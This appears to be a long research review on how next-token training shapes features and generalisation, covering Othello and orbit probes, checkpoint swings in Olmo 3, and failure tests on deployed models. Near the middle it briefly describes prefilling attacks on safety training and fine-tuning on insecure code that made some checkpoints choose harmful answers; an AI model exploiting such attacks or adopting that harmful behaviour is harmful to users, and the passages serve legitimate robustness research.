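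How well a linear probe can read the board depends on how the discs are labelled. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains that the board is linearly readable only from the point of view of the player to move. Li and colleagues' linear probes, which looked for black and white discs, reached only 76–79% accuracy. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier studies found that the model first updates its record of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves.

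So next-token training can build something much deeper than a list of common openings. But most of the board is often irrelevant to the next move. Rofin and colleagues call an occupied square useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. They trained a smaller Othello model and found that linear probes read useless squares less accurately than useful ones at every layer, with a wider gap in deeper layers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each route's influence:

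| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

As expected, direct learning had no detectable effect on useless squares. Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, it accounts for nearly all of the difference between useful and useless squares. Useless squares still received about half as much total influence as useful ones, mostly from sharing. This makes sense because a disc that has no bearing on the current move may determine the next one, and the same weights track it in both cases.

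The intervals come from one training run and only the 16 central squares. Results for individual squares were noisy. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact proportions may not hold in another run.

### Features in language models

Rofin and colleagues found a different balance when they trained four-layer models on short extracts from TinyStories, with and without pre-caching. Without it, the loss was 3.29 nats per token instead of 2.53, so the model gave the true token, on geometric average, less than half the probability that the model with pre-caching did. But the 20 grammatical features they tracked, such as whether a token was a noun or the subject of a verb, came mainly from direct learning, and pre-caching contributed little. This is plausible because a word's grammatical role is strong evidence about what kind of word comes next.

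The exception was a feature for how far into the original story the extract was. In the two middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did. Knowing whether a story is near its beginning or its end helps little in predicting the next word, but it helps somewhat in predicting many later ones.

Repeating the training of a large model is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, the researchers used a substitute that needs only the finished network. They took about 14,500 features that another tool had extracted, removed each one where it was most active, and measured the change in the model's predictions. Their score for a feature is

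Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

The scores ran from 0.002 to over 13,000. Features for code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. A feature for class and method definitions had the highest score, which fits the idea of pre-caching, because a definition at the top of a program constrains what can come much later. A feature for the article "An" had one of the lowest scores. These scores describe the finished model, so they are only indirect evidence about what built the features during training.

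Rofin and colleagues trained a linear predictor to use the model's internal state to guess tokens up to five places further ahead. The predictor relied less on features with high Q than on features with low Q, so the results don't support treating a high Q as a sign of planning. The researchers conclude that a model's apparent ability to look ahead comes mostly from features it needs for the next token, which happen to be informative about later ones too.

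### Testing what a model does with its features

A linear probe shows that information is present in a model but not whether the model uses it, which matters more for generalisation. For example, a model could accurately represent the state of an Othello board and still not use that representation when someone adapts the model to a new task.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test of this, the inductive bias probe. It works by giving a trained model too little information to settle a question and looking for a pattern in its guesses. For Othello, the steps are:

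1. Assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each possible board.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples, each a list of moves with the label of the resulting board.
3. Record the copy's guesses for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat this 100 times with new random labels.

The labels are random, so there is no right answer for a board the copy hasn't seen. But different orders of the same moves sometimes lead to the same board, and a model that thinks in terms of boards should then give the same guess for both. The two scores, before rescaling, are

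respecting state = how often two guesses agree when the boards are the same

distinguishing state = 1 − how often two guesses agree when the boards differ

Both scores are needed because a model that always predicts 1 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states at all. After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's.

### Orbits without Newton's law

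The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Each token stood for a narrow range of positions, and the model learned to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

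They then fine-tuned it on small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that used Newtonian mechanics should have made similar predictions for systems in similar states, but this one mostly didn't. It also did badly at predicting the force on planets in our solar system after they fine-tuned it on 1% of the true values.

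In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on force strengths from thousands of systems. They then summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples gave five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions.

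Vafa and colleagues read a little too much into the formulas when they conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A search that can use sines and cosines will return an odd formula whenever the predictions are noisy, so the five strange formulas show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the model has five laws.

They also gave a similar problem to the chatbots o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions along an orbit and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models are now out of date, and the test covered only five solar systems.

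### Objections to the orbit experiment

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment to check this in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They fitted a linear probe to the model's internal state without changing the model, and tested it on orbits outside the training range. Its readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. In the layers that changed most, fine-tuning had weakened the features for speed and distance but not those for mass.

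Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more in pre-training than it did. On a supernova simulation that none of the pre-trained models predicted well, Internò and colleagues got a correlation of only 0.21 from a linear probe but 0.71 after full fine-tuning. The network evidently learned the task from the fine-tuning examples.

They blame the collapse in the orbit experiment on narrow data, because every example in the fine-tuning set had the same star mass. This seems right for the test on our own solar system, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model also failed the larger test, which used thousands of systems with different star masses. Vafa and colleagues had also varied the length of fine-tuning in their Othello experiments. The Transformer's scores after 10 steps were close to those after 500 (0.78 and 0.71 for respecting state, 0.59 and 0.63 for distinguishing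 it), which means that long fine-tuning didn't cause the low scores.

The two findings are compatible. The model held information about force that a probe could read with an average error of about 25%, but it didn't use it when learning a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Many different descriptions of a situation may be readable from one network, and a linear probe can't show which one the network relies on.

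Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *From Kepler to Newton*, this time to the model's design. Cutting each coordinate into 7,000 tokens hides the fact that neighbouring positions are close together, because the network starts with an unrelated embedding for every token and has to learn the geometry. They found that the model released by Vafa and colleagues had learned it only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 between the true coordinates and the best linear readout of them. Without precise positions, a model can't calculate distances precisely, let alone forces.

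Liu and colleagues therefore trained Transformers to predict coordinates as continuous numbers, and varied how many past positions the models could see:

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same architecture can learn either Newton's or Kepler's description of a planet's motion, depending on how many positions it is given. With two, the model had to calculate how the motion was changing, as Newton would, while with 100 it could fit an ellipse and follow the curve, as Kepler would.

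But the models that saw more positions, which were less Newtonian, also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. This counts against treating the original result as a failure to learn anything general. Fitting an ellipse is a general rule for orbits that works for planets the model has never seen. Questions about forces require a different rule, which nothing in the prediction task favoured.

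### Different states with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues trained five architectures on Othello. All of them predicted legal moves at least 99% of the time, but they scored well short of perfect on the inductive bias probe. The Transformer, for example, scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it.

They also tried a much simpler world, called a lattice, in which each token moves a marker left or right along a row of up to five squares, or keeps it in place. Every model made only legal moves on five squares, but the probe scores fell as the row got longer. The Transformer did worst, scoring 0.48 and 0.68 on five squares, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for the LSTM. The gap may reflect the preference for step-by-step updating that Ebrahimi and colleagues found in recurrent networks.

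The pattern in the errors points to the training objective. On squares 2, 3 and 4 of the row, all three moves are legal, so the next token gives no reason to tell those squares apart. Likewise, two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves. The table gives the score for distinguishing pairs of different states, according to whether the legal next tokens were the same:

| Model | Lattice, same next tokens | Lattice, different | Othello, same next tokens | Othello, different |
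|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (a simple recurrent network) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five models were more likely to confuse states that allow the same next tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the boards often had discs of the wrong colour but still implied the correct set of legal moves, so the models had learned enough about the board to predict which moves were legal.

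None of the scores is near zero, so the models kept at least some information about the other distinctions. This fits Rofin and colleagues' measurements, in which useless squares still received a signal, though a weaker one.

It is less clear how well the probe predicts performance on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello models on three questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. Pre-training improved accuracy a great deal, raising the Transformer's score on that question from 75.4% to 95.6%. But the probe gave the Transformer without pre-training a higher score for distinguishing state (0.84 against 0.62) and an equal score for respecting it.

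The paper reports that models with better probe scores did better on these questions, and it gives correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. The correlations are about the same size but negative when calculated from the published scores of all ten models, trained and untrained. The paper combines the two probe scores by dividing the score for respecting state by one minus the score for distinguishing it. This gives a high value to an untrained RNN that scored 0.99 for distinguishing state but only 0.23 for respecting it. Random guesses would also get a perfect score for distinguishing state, because they differ about half the time, as often as the random labels do, and that rate is rescaled to 1. So the probe is good evidence about which states a model confuses, but a poor basis for ranking models by how well they will adapt.

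### Sharing across positions and across texts

A feature can be present even where it doesn't reduce the loss, which is encouraging for the optimistic version of the shared-feature account. An Othello model tracks a disc through moves on which the disc doesn't matter, mostly because the same weights track discs that do. A similar process could give a language model abilities that are rarely needed to predict its training text at a given point. The Othello model also learned to represent the board, which is hardly a surface pattern, so the pessimistic version is wrong if it means that next-token training learns only shallow features.

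The pessimistic version is better supported on which features training leaves out. A distinction that matters later can still get a training signal through pre-caching, and one that matters at other positions can spread by sharing. But a distinction that never changes any token gets no signal by any of the three routes. A model might still learn it as a by-product of something else, and the force that Internò and colleagues could read from the orbit model may be an example. A new task that depends on such a distinction is a hard kind of OOD test, even if every input looks familiar. It is hard because nothing in the training text favoured learning the distinction, not because shallow features crowded out the deeper one, as the pessimistic version usually has it.

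Circuit sharing is also easy to confuse with the sharing of features across different kinds of text. Circuit sharing happens because a Transformer runs the same weights at every position, so it would happen even in a model trained on only one kind of text. The frequency-times-benefit argument concerns features that help in many kinds of text, such as a way of tracking quantities that works in recipes, invoices and physics problems. The Othello experiments used only Othello games and the story experiments used only children's stories, so neither tested for such features.

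A language model uses the same weights for recipes and invoices, so a circuit learned from one could run on the other. This depends on the network representing the two similarly enough for the circuit to respond to both. The three-way split can't show whether this happens, because its shared part combines every signal that bypasses the chosen state. A more direct test would train a model on two kinds of text, reward a feature in only one, and check whether the feature also appears in the other.

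## Surface patterns and general rules across training checkpoints

After a surprising word, a language model can base its next prediction on that word or on the rest of the sentence. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, studied openings such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". One way to guess the next word is to look only at the last word and predict whatever usually follows "ate". Another is to ignore the last word and average over the words that might have appeared in its place. They trained small recurrent networks and Transformers on English, Finnish, Mandarin and artificial languages, and found that a blend of the two guesses usually matched the models' predictions better than either alone. The best blend raised each guess's probabilities to a power, multiplied them and rescaled the result. English models relied somewhat more on the last word,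 while Finnish and Mandarin models relied more on the rest of the sentence. Differences in word order and grammar didn't explain why.

Checkpoints can show how the balance between surface patterns and general rules changes during training. If the pessimistic version of the shared-feature account is right, general rules should take over late or never. If the optimistic version is right, they should take over once they cover enough cases. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead found that large models switched from general rules to surface patterns and back again, even after trillions of tokens.

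### Six tests with a tempting answer

Wen and colleagues tested checkpoints from two open model families, Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion and 70 billion). Olmo 3's developers released hundreds of checkpoints, and Apertus's released just over 40. The study used only the main pre-training stage, in which the data comes in random order, so no planned change of data can explain a change in behaviour. Undertraining can't explain it either, because the models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as recommended by the Chinchilla rule, a common guide to the most efficient amount for a given model size.

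Each test sets a tempting answer against the correct one:

| Test | What comes before the question | Question | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | Reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive | Equations that all have the answer 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive | Sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
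| Truthy | Claims that are obviously true or false | "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
| Intuitive | Nothing | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona | 90 to 102 generic facts about a historical figure, such as the name of Hitler's dog | Who is your doctor? | None in particular | Theo Morell |

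In every test except the last, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers instead of asking it to write one, so badly formatted answers couldn't lower the score.

Wen and colleagues call a model that gives the tempting answer a "parrot" and one that gives the correct answer "intelligence". These labels are too strong for some of the tests. For example, a model that calls a cheerful review "positive" is hardly parroting, since it is using the word in its normal sense. The tests measure which of two regularities a model follows when the two conflict.

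In the persona test, the larger Olmo 3 model identified Hitler from the facts about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Zhang and Chen's small models had a similar weakness, usually finding the bridge but often failing on the second hop.

The choice of checkpoint also affected what models learned from fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers trained checkpoints on the distances between "city123" and real cities, then asked them to identify city123. In another, they trained checkpoints to write insecure code and measured how likely they were to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what to do about an annoying husband. Training on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

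### "Answer plus one" and the rival explanations

The full version of the "answer plus one" test starts with 32 solved problems, beginning with 8 − 7 and 1 + 1, whose answers run from 1 to 32 in order. The model then has to answer a problem such as 68 − 62. Adding one to the previous answer gives 33, while doing the arithmetic gives 6. Both methods fit all 32 examples, so the examples don't determine which one the model should use.

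Olmo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The 0% score means that it chose the pattern's answer on all 494 questions. Forgetting how to subtract would not by itself explain why it chose 33 over 6.

Noisy evaluation can't account for a drop that large. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured the usual variation between checkpoints. A billion-weight model's scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, stayed within a range of 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints. Wen and colleagues also tested their models on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematical word problems, and the scores were stable throughout training. This suggests that the model could still do arithmetic at 2.19 trillion tokens but didn't use it when a counting pattern was available.

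*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reported that the loss on individual passages can suddenly rise or fall while the average loss falls smoothly, so the average can hide these changes.

The metric is a more serious worry, because accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong. If many questions are close calls, a tiny change in the model can flip all of them. To check this, Wen and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one, and the swings remained.

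That rules out a pure scoring artefact, but a fairly small change inside the model could still be responsible. As an invented example, suppose the model blends two predictions in the way that Bau and Andreas described. Subtraction gives 6 a probability of 0.9999 and 33 the remaining 0.0001, and the counting pattern gives the reverse. If subtraction has a weight of 0.6 and the pattern 0.4, the blend gives 6 a probability of 86%. Swapping the weights lowers that to 14%, even though both computations are still intact. A large swing in probability therefore needn't mean that the model lost one circuit and rebuilt it later.

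Another possible explanation is that large training steps make the weights bounce from side to side while the average loss keeps falling, so a checkpoint's answers depend on where in the bounce it was saved. Wen and colleagues tested this by training a checkpoint for one more step on random pre-training text. Its answers hardly changed, even at a learning rate of 0.01, more than 16 times the highest rate that *Olmo 3* gives for this model.

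So the checkpoints weren't unstable enough for a single update to change the score sharply. But at 8 million tokens per update, about 2,500 updates separated the score of 81% from the score of 0%. Many small changes in the same direction could add up over that many updates, and the one-step test can't detect them.

Averaging is a better test of bouncing, because if the weights bounce around a stable centre, the average of several checkpoints should be close to that centre. Wen and colleagues averaged the weights of five checkpoints along the swinging curve, which made the swings smaller but didn't remove them. Bouncing may therefore explain some of the swinging, but probably not all of it.

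### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model has limited capacity, so general circuits have to compete for it with shallow ones it learned earlier. The text in each stretch of training then influences which kind dominates. This is close to the pessimistic version of the shared-feature account, except that neither kind dominates permanently.

The experiments establish the swings and give some evidence that the data influences them. The claim about capacity is conjecture, because the study didn't locate the competing circuits or measure how much of the network they take up. In the original post of May 2026, Wen and colleagues described the two behaviours as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits" and wrote that the data "decides" which circuits win, but they softened this to "may decide" in the abstract of the September paper.

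The evidence on data comes from a small experiment with "answer plus one". The researchers continued training an intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3 32B, either on text from stretches of the original run that had moved the model towards the pattern or on text from stretches that had moved it towards arithmetic. Each selection kept the model's behaviour fairly steady in the expected direction, while randomly chosen text led to large swings. This is good evidence that data matters for this test. But the researchers used the same test to choose the text and to judge the result, so the experiment doesn't show that the selected text improves generalisation more broadly.

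Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, provide separate evidence that tasks compete for a network's capacity. They first analysed a simple network that learns many tasks at once and can hold only N features. At the optimum, it keeps the N features with the largest product of frequency and size, which is much like ranking features by how much they reduce the loss. If a rare feature falls below that cut-off, the network learns a little of it whenever an example appears, then overwrites it while training on common tasks. A larger network can fit the common tasks almost completely, so their gradients shrink and the network retains what it has learned of the rare feature until the next example.

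Huang and colleagues found signs of the same process in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. They gave 100 tokens a hidden order and inserted examples that compared two of them into ordinary pre-training text. When the examples were rare, only the larger models learned the task. Models also did worse with 100 examples in every hundredth batch than with one in each batch, although the total was the same, which suggests that they forgot some of the task between those batches.

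This supports the idea that common tasks can displace rare ones in a small network. It is weaker support for the explanation of mode-hopping, Wen and colleagues' name for the swings, because the competition was between ordinary text and a rare task, not between a shallow and a general way of doing the same task. The largest model also had only an eighth as many weights as Olmo 3 32B.

The swings may occur even without a shortage of capacity. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training set, but only the second worked on the OOD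 test.

All the models scored 100% in-distribution. On the OOD test, some runs settled at 0% or 100%, while others kept switching between the two rules. The outcome depended partly on other sentences that the models learned to copy. Models could learn the correct rule when some of these sentences had a clause inside the subject, like the unicorn sentence, but all 50 runs failed when none did. Runs trained on a mixture of sentence types often ended with different rules depending on the random seed.

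These models had six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, so they probably had enough capacity for both rules. Their swings seem more likely to have occurred because the two rules fit the training questions equally well. The same could be true of Olmo 3. Ordinary text contains many numbered lists, where the next number is one more than the last, and many sums, where it isn't. Either kind of text could change which rule the model follows when a prompt resembles both.

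### What larger models do differently

Larger models gave the correct answer more often. Olmo 3 7B stayed near 0% on a letter-counting test throughout training and mostly gave the intuitive but wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. The 32B model often got such problems right, but its accuracy could suddenly collapse. The capacity explanation would predict this if extra capacity helps but doesn't end the competition between surface patterns and general rules.

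But the larger model used much more computation per token. When Wen and colleagues plotted the results against total computation instead of tokens, the larger models had no advantage. The benefit could therefore come from more training computation rather than extra room for circuits.

In most cases, a model's scores on different datasets didn't rise and fall together across checkpoints, which suggests that the whole model wasn't switching between a shallow and a general mode. The correlation was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews with flipped labels, and close to zero between reviews and questions about topics. The scores did move together when the researchers only reworded the same reviews. Correlations were higher in larger models, but usually still low. Most of the switches seem to be specific to a task and to the cues in its prompts, so the term "mode-hopping" is a little misleading.

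These results are hard to fit into either version of the shared-feature account. The larger models could apply general rules even when a surface pattern was also available, which counts against the claim that shallow features keep such rules from forming. But the models didn't always keep using a rule after learning it, although the optimistic version tends to assume that they will.

### Choosing a checkpoint

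Developers normally build on the last checkpoint of a training stage, but an earlier one may generalise better. Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on most of their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. They fine-tuned both on mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, then tested them on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. Neither score is high, since guessing among four options would give 25%, but the earlier checkpoint beat chance by more than twice as much as the later one.

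After general post-training that included a thousand safety examples, the earlier checkpoint also resisted prefilling attacks better, scoring 53% for robustness against 21% for the later checkpoint. In a prefilling attack, someone writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Further pre-training and the later stage rich in mathematics and code improved performance on familiar problems but not on these two tests.

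This result is striking for tests that are so easy to run, but it comes from two hand-picked checkpoints and a few others near them, all from one training run. It also covers only supervised fine-tuning. According to the May post, Wen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but the model's written reasoning quickly became very short and the attempt failed.

### Do simpler solutions generalise better?

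Many researchers expect simple solutions to generalise better than complicated ones, and simplicity bias is a common explanation for why neural networks generalise. The checkpoints allow a test of this idea because they come from the same model and nearby ones have similar losses, yet some follow the rule and others don't.

Wen and colleagues calculated several measures of complexity from the models' internal states and gradients. One was effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the internal states vary across the test questions. If simpler solutions generalise better, a lower rank should go with higher accuracy. It did in some layers, but in others a higher rank was strongly associated with higher accuracy. Even within one layer, checkpoints that generalised well could have a high or a low rank.

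The average correlations were 0.35 to 0.56, but the researchers had picked the best layer for each measure, and random numbers put through the same selection gave correlations of about 0.4. Some measures had correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 on certain datasets and almost none on others.

Wen and colleagues wrote in May that this falsified the "monolithic belief" that simpler solutions generalise better. The September paper moves the experiment to an appendix and concludes, more cautiously, that no single measure of this kind captures generalisation. The cautious conclusion is right, because effective rank is very different from the length of the shortest program, which is what simplicity means in Solomonoff induction. A network could use many directions to carry out a short rule. The result still shows that effective rank is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint.

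### Predictions and exact frequencies

A model can minimise its next-token training loss without learning any general rules. The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each token after a text, such as "hot" after "The soup was too", equals the fraction of times that token followed the text in the training data. If a text occurs only once, the best prediction gives the token that came next a probability of 1. A model that achieved this for every text would have memorised its training data, but the data provides no such frequencies for texts it doesn't contain.

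Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured how close Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights come to this solution. Izzo sampled about 84,000 strings of 1 to 64 tokens from the models' public training data and compared the models' predictions with the exact next-token frequencies in that data. The measure was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. It is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and 1 when they assign probability to entirely different tokens.

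For 20% of the strings, the distance was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match. This doesn't mean that models reproduce the frequencies for a fifth of all text. Most long strings occur only once, so Izzo deliberately included many common ones. Agreement generally improved with model size and training, but many strings remained far from a match. These are examples from the largest model:

| Text | Occurrences | Distance | Uncertainty in the data (nats) | Uncertainty of the model (nats) |
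|---|---|---|---|---|
| ref-type="supplementary- | 6,402,143 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| @Expose private String | 14,151 | 0.79 | 5.74 | 6.91 |
| there are some pretty serious challenges, like | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.15 |

The best matches were mostly pieces of code, markup or templates that occur many thousands of times and nearly always continue the same way. For these, the model's predictions are practically the same as memorised statistics.

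The sentence about challenges occurs once, so the training loss on it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the word that followed. Instead, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 470 tokens. This raises its training loss somewhat but is far more sensible, because a writer could continue the sentence in many ways. Most of the worst matches were rare strings like this one, which is evidence that the models had learned something more general than a record of what followed each string.

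The programming example is harder to explain. The data contains over 14,000 examples of "private String", each followed by a name that the programmer chose, yet the model's probabilities for the next token were quite different from the frequencies in the data. Among common strings, the match was worse when the next token was more uncertain in the data, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model. So a poor match isn't always a sign of useful generalisation, because sometimes the model hasn't learned the frequencies even with plenty of data.

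Izzo tested two possible reasons. The first was that a Transformer computes its scores for all tokens from a limited number of internal dimensions, which restricts the predictions it can make. This wasn't the main reason, because a much simpler model with the same restriction, fitted directly to the sampled frequencies, came far closer to them than the Transformer did. The second was chance differences between training runs. These weren't the main reason either, at least in the larger models, since two runs resembled each other more than either resembled the data.

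Another comparison tested for rote memorisation of training windows, the fixed-length blocks of text that a model trains on. A model that had memorised them should match the frequencies of strings at the start of a window better than those of strings further in. Izzo found almost no difference, but the difference was large when the same kind of model trained 500 times on each of just two batches.

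This method can't test a model on new strings, because they have no frequencies in the training data. But Izzo also followed individual strings through training, and some of the largest model's least stable predictions were for rare but predictable strings, such as lists of program error messages. Each exact string appeared too rarely for the model to memorise it, so the prediction depended on what the model had learned from similar text. The probability it gave to the right token kept rising and falling, while its predictions for the most heavily repeated templates were much steadier.

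## Tests of deployed models on unfamiliar tasks

Tests of deployed models reveal less about causes than controlled experiments do, but they show which unfamiliar tasks the models still fail. Results from 2026 are very uneven. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, while some of the best models still miscount objects in pictures.

### Predicting failures from the training task

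In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to predict a chatbot's failures from its training. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) They compare language models to the human spine, which evolved for walking on four legs and causes back pain in people who walk on two. They expect a model trained to predict Internet text to have trouble with other tasks too, and its performance to depend on how probable the text is, even when the task has only one right answer.

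The argument is Bayesian. For a statistical predictor, the probability of an answer depends on two things:

probability of answer ∝ (how common the answer is as text) × (how well it fits the input)

Suppose a model has to count 29 letters and its internal count is slightly imprecise, so that 29 fits three times as well as 30. If 30 is five times as common in text, multiplying fit by frequency favours 30 by five to three. With an exact count, 30 wouldn't fit at all, and its frequency would make no difference. By this argument, an answer's probability in text should matter only when the model's computation is imprecise, so the effect should fade as models get better at the task.

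McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

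A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the sentence says. GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. The two are equally hard, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the Internet.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that is long out of date, so the scores are now only of historical interest. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) found the same tendency in a small open model, Llama 3 8B, which favoured common numbers such as multiples of 10 when counting and common words when decoding ciphers.

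The pessimistic version of the shared-feature account would predict these errors, since knowing which words are common helps far more often than knowing how to decode a cipher.

### What remains in reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early test of whether other kinds of training would remove the effect, because OpenAI had used RL to train it to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave a preview version some of the same tasks. On the cipher, it scored 92% when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. Both scores are far above GPT-4's, but the gap of 45 percentage points is no smaller than GPT-4's 38.

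The gap between common and rare versions of a task had nearly disappeared, perhaps because o1 was close to a perfect score on both. To check this, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them substantially better into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On the cipher task, it did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was a very likely sentence, but worse with 12 when it wasn't. o1 also used far more reasoning tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words, the rarer task, than from the first letters, though it was almost perfect at both.

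It is unclear how much of this remains in late-2026 models, because the closest tests of newer models measure slightly different things. Basic letter counting is mostly solved for models that reason before answering. In a side experiment in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a lot of it.

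In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models from late 2024 and 2025 to count the items in lists of cities, chemicals, people's names, addresses, phone numbers or emojis. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 differed by 41 percentage points between its best and worst categories, and setting it to reason for longer tended to widen the gap. Putting a tag around each item to make its boundaries clear left o3's gap unchanged. Kimi K2 had the smallest gap, at 6 points. Ríos-García and colleagues found it surprising that better models had larger gaps, but a model that counts everything badly has little room for one. This test is related to the cipher test, but it varied the kind of item rather than the probability of the answer.

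The format of a list can affect how well a model counts its items. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that one frontier model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Models were almost always right below their limits, and accuracy collapsed just above them. Section signs are much rarer than commas as separators, which may explain the difference, though they may also divide into tokens differently.

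The effect of probability therefore seems to have shrunk greatly on short, easy cases but to persist near the limit of what a model can do. This is roughly what the Bayesian argument predicts.

### Small changes to an easy problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed only the numbers in a short puzzle. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Using other small numbers doesn't change the problem's structure or difficulty.

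In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 solved one nearly every time and another almost never. It averaged 48%, compared with 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 59% for GPT-4o, and most other models stayed below 40%. Models that had failed the original question did well on every version when asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, so the failures weren't due to trouble with small numbers or family terms.

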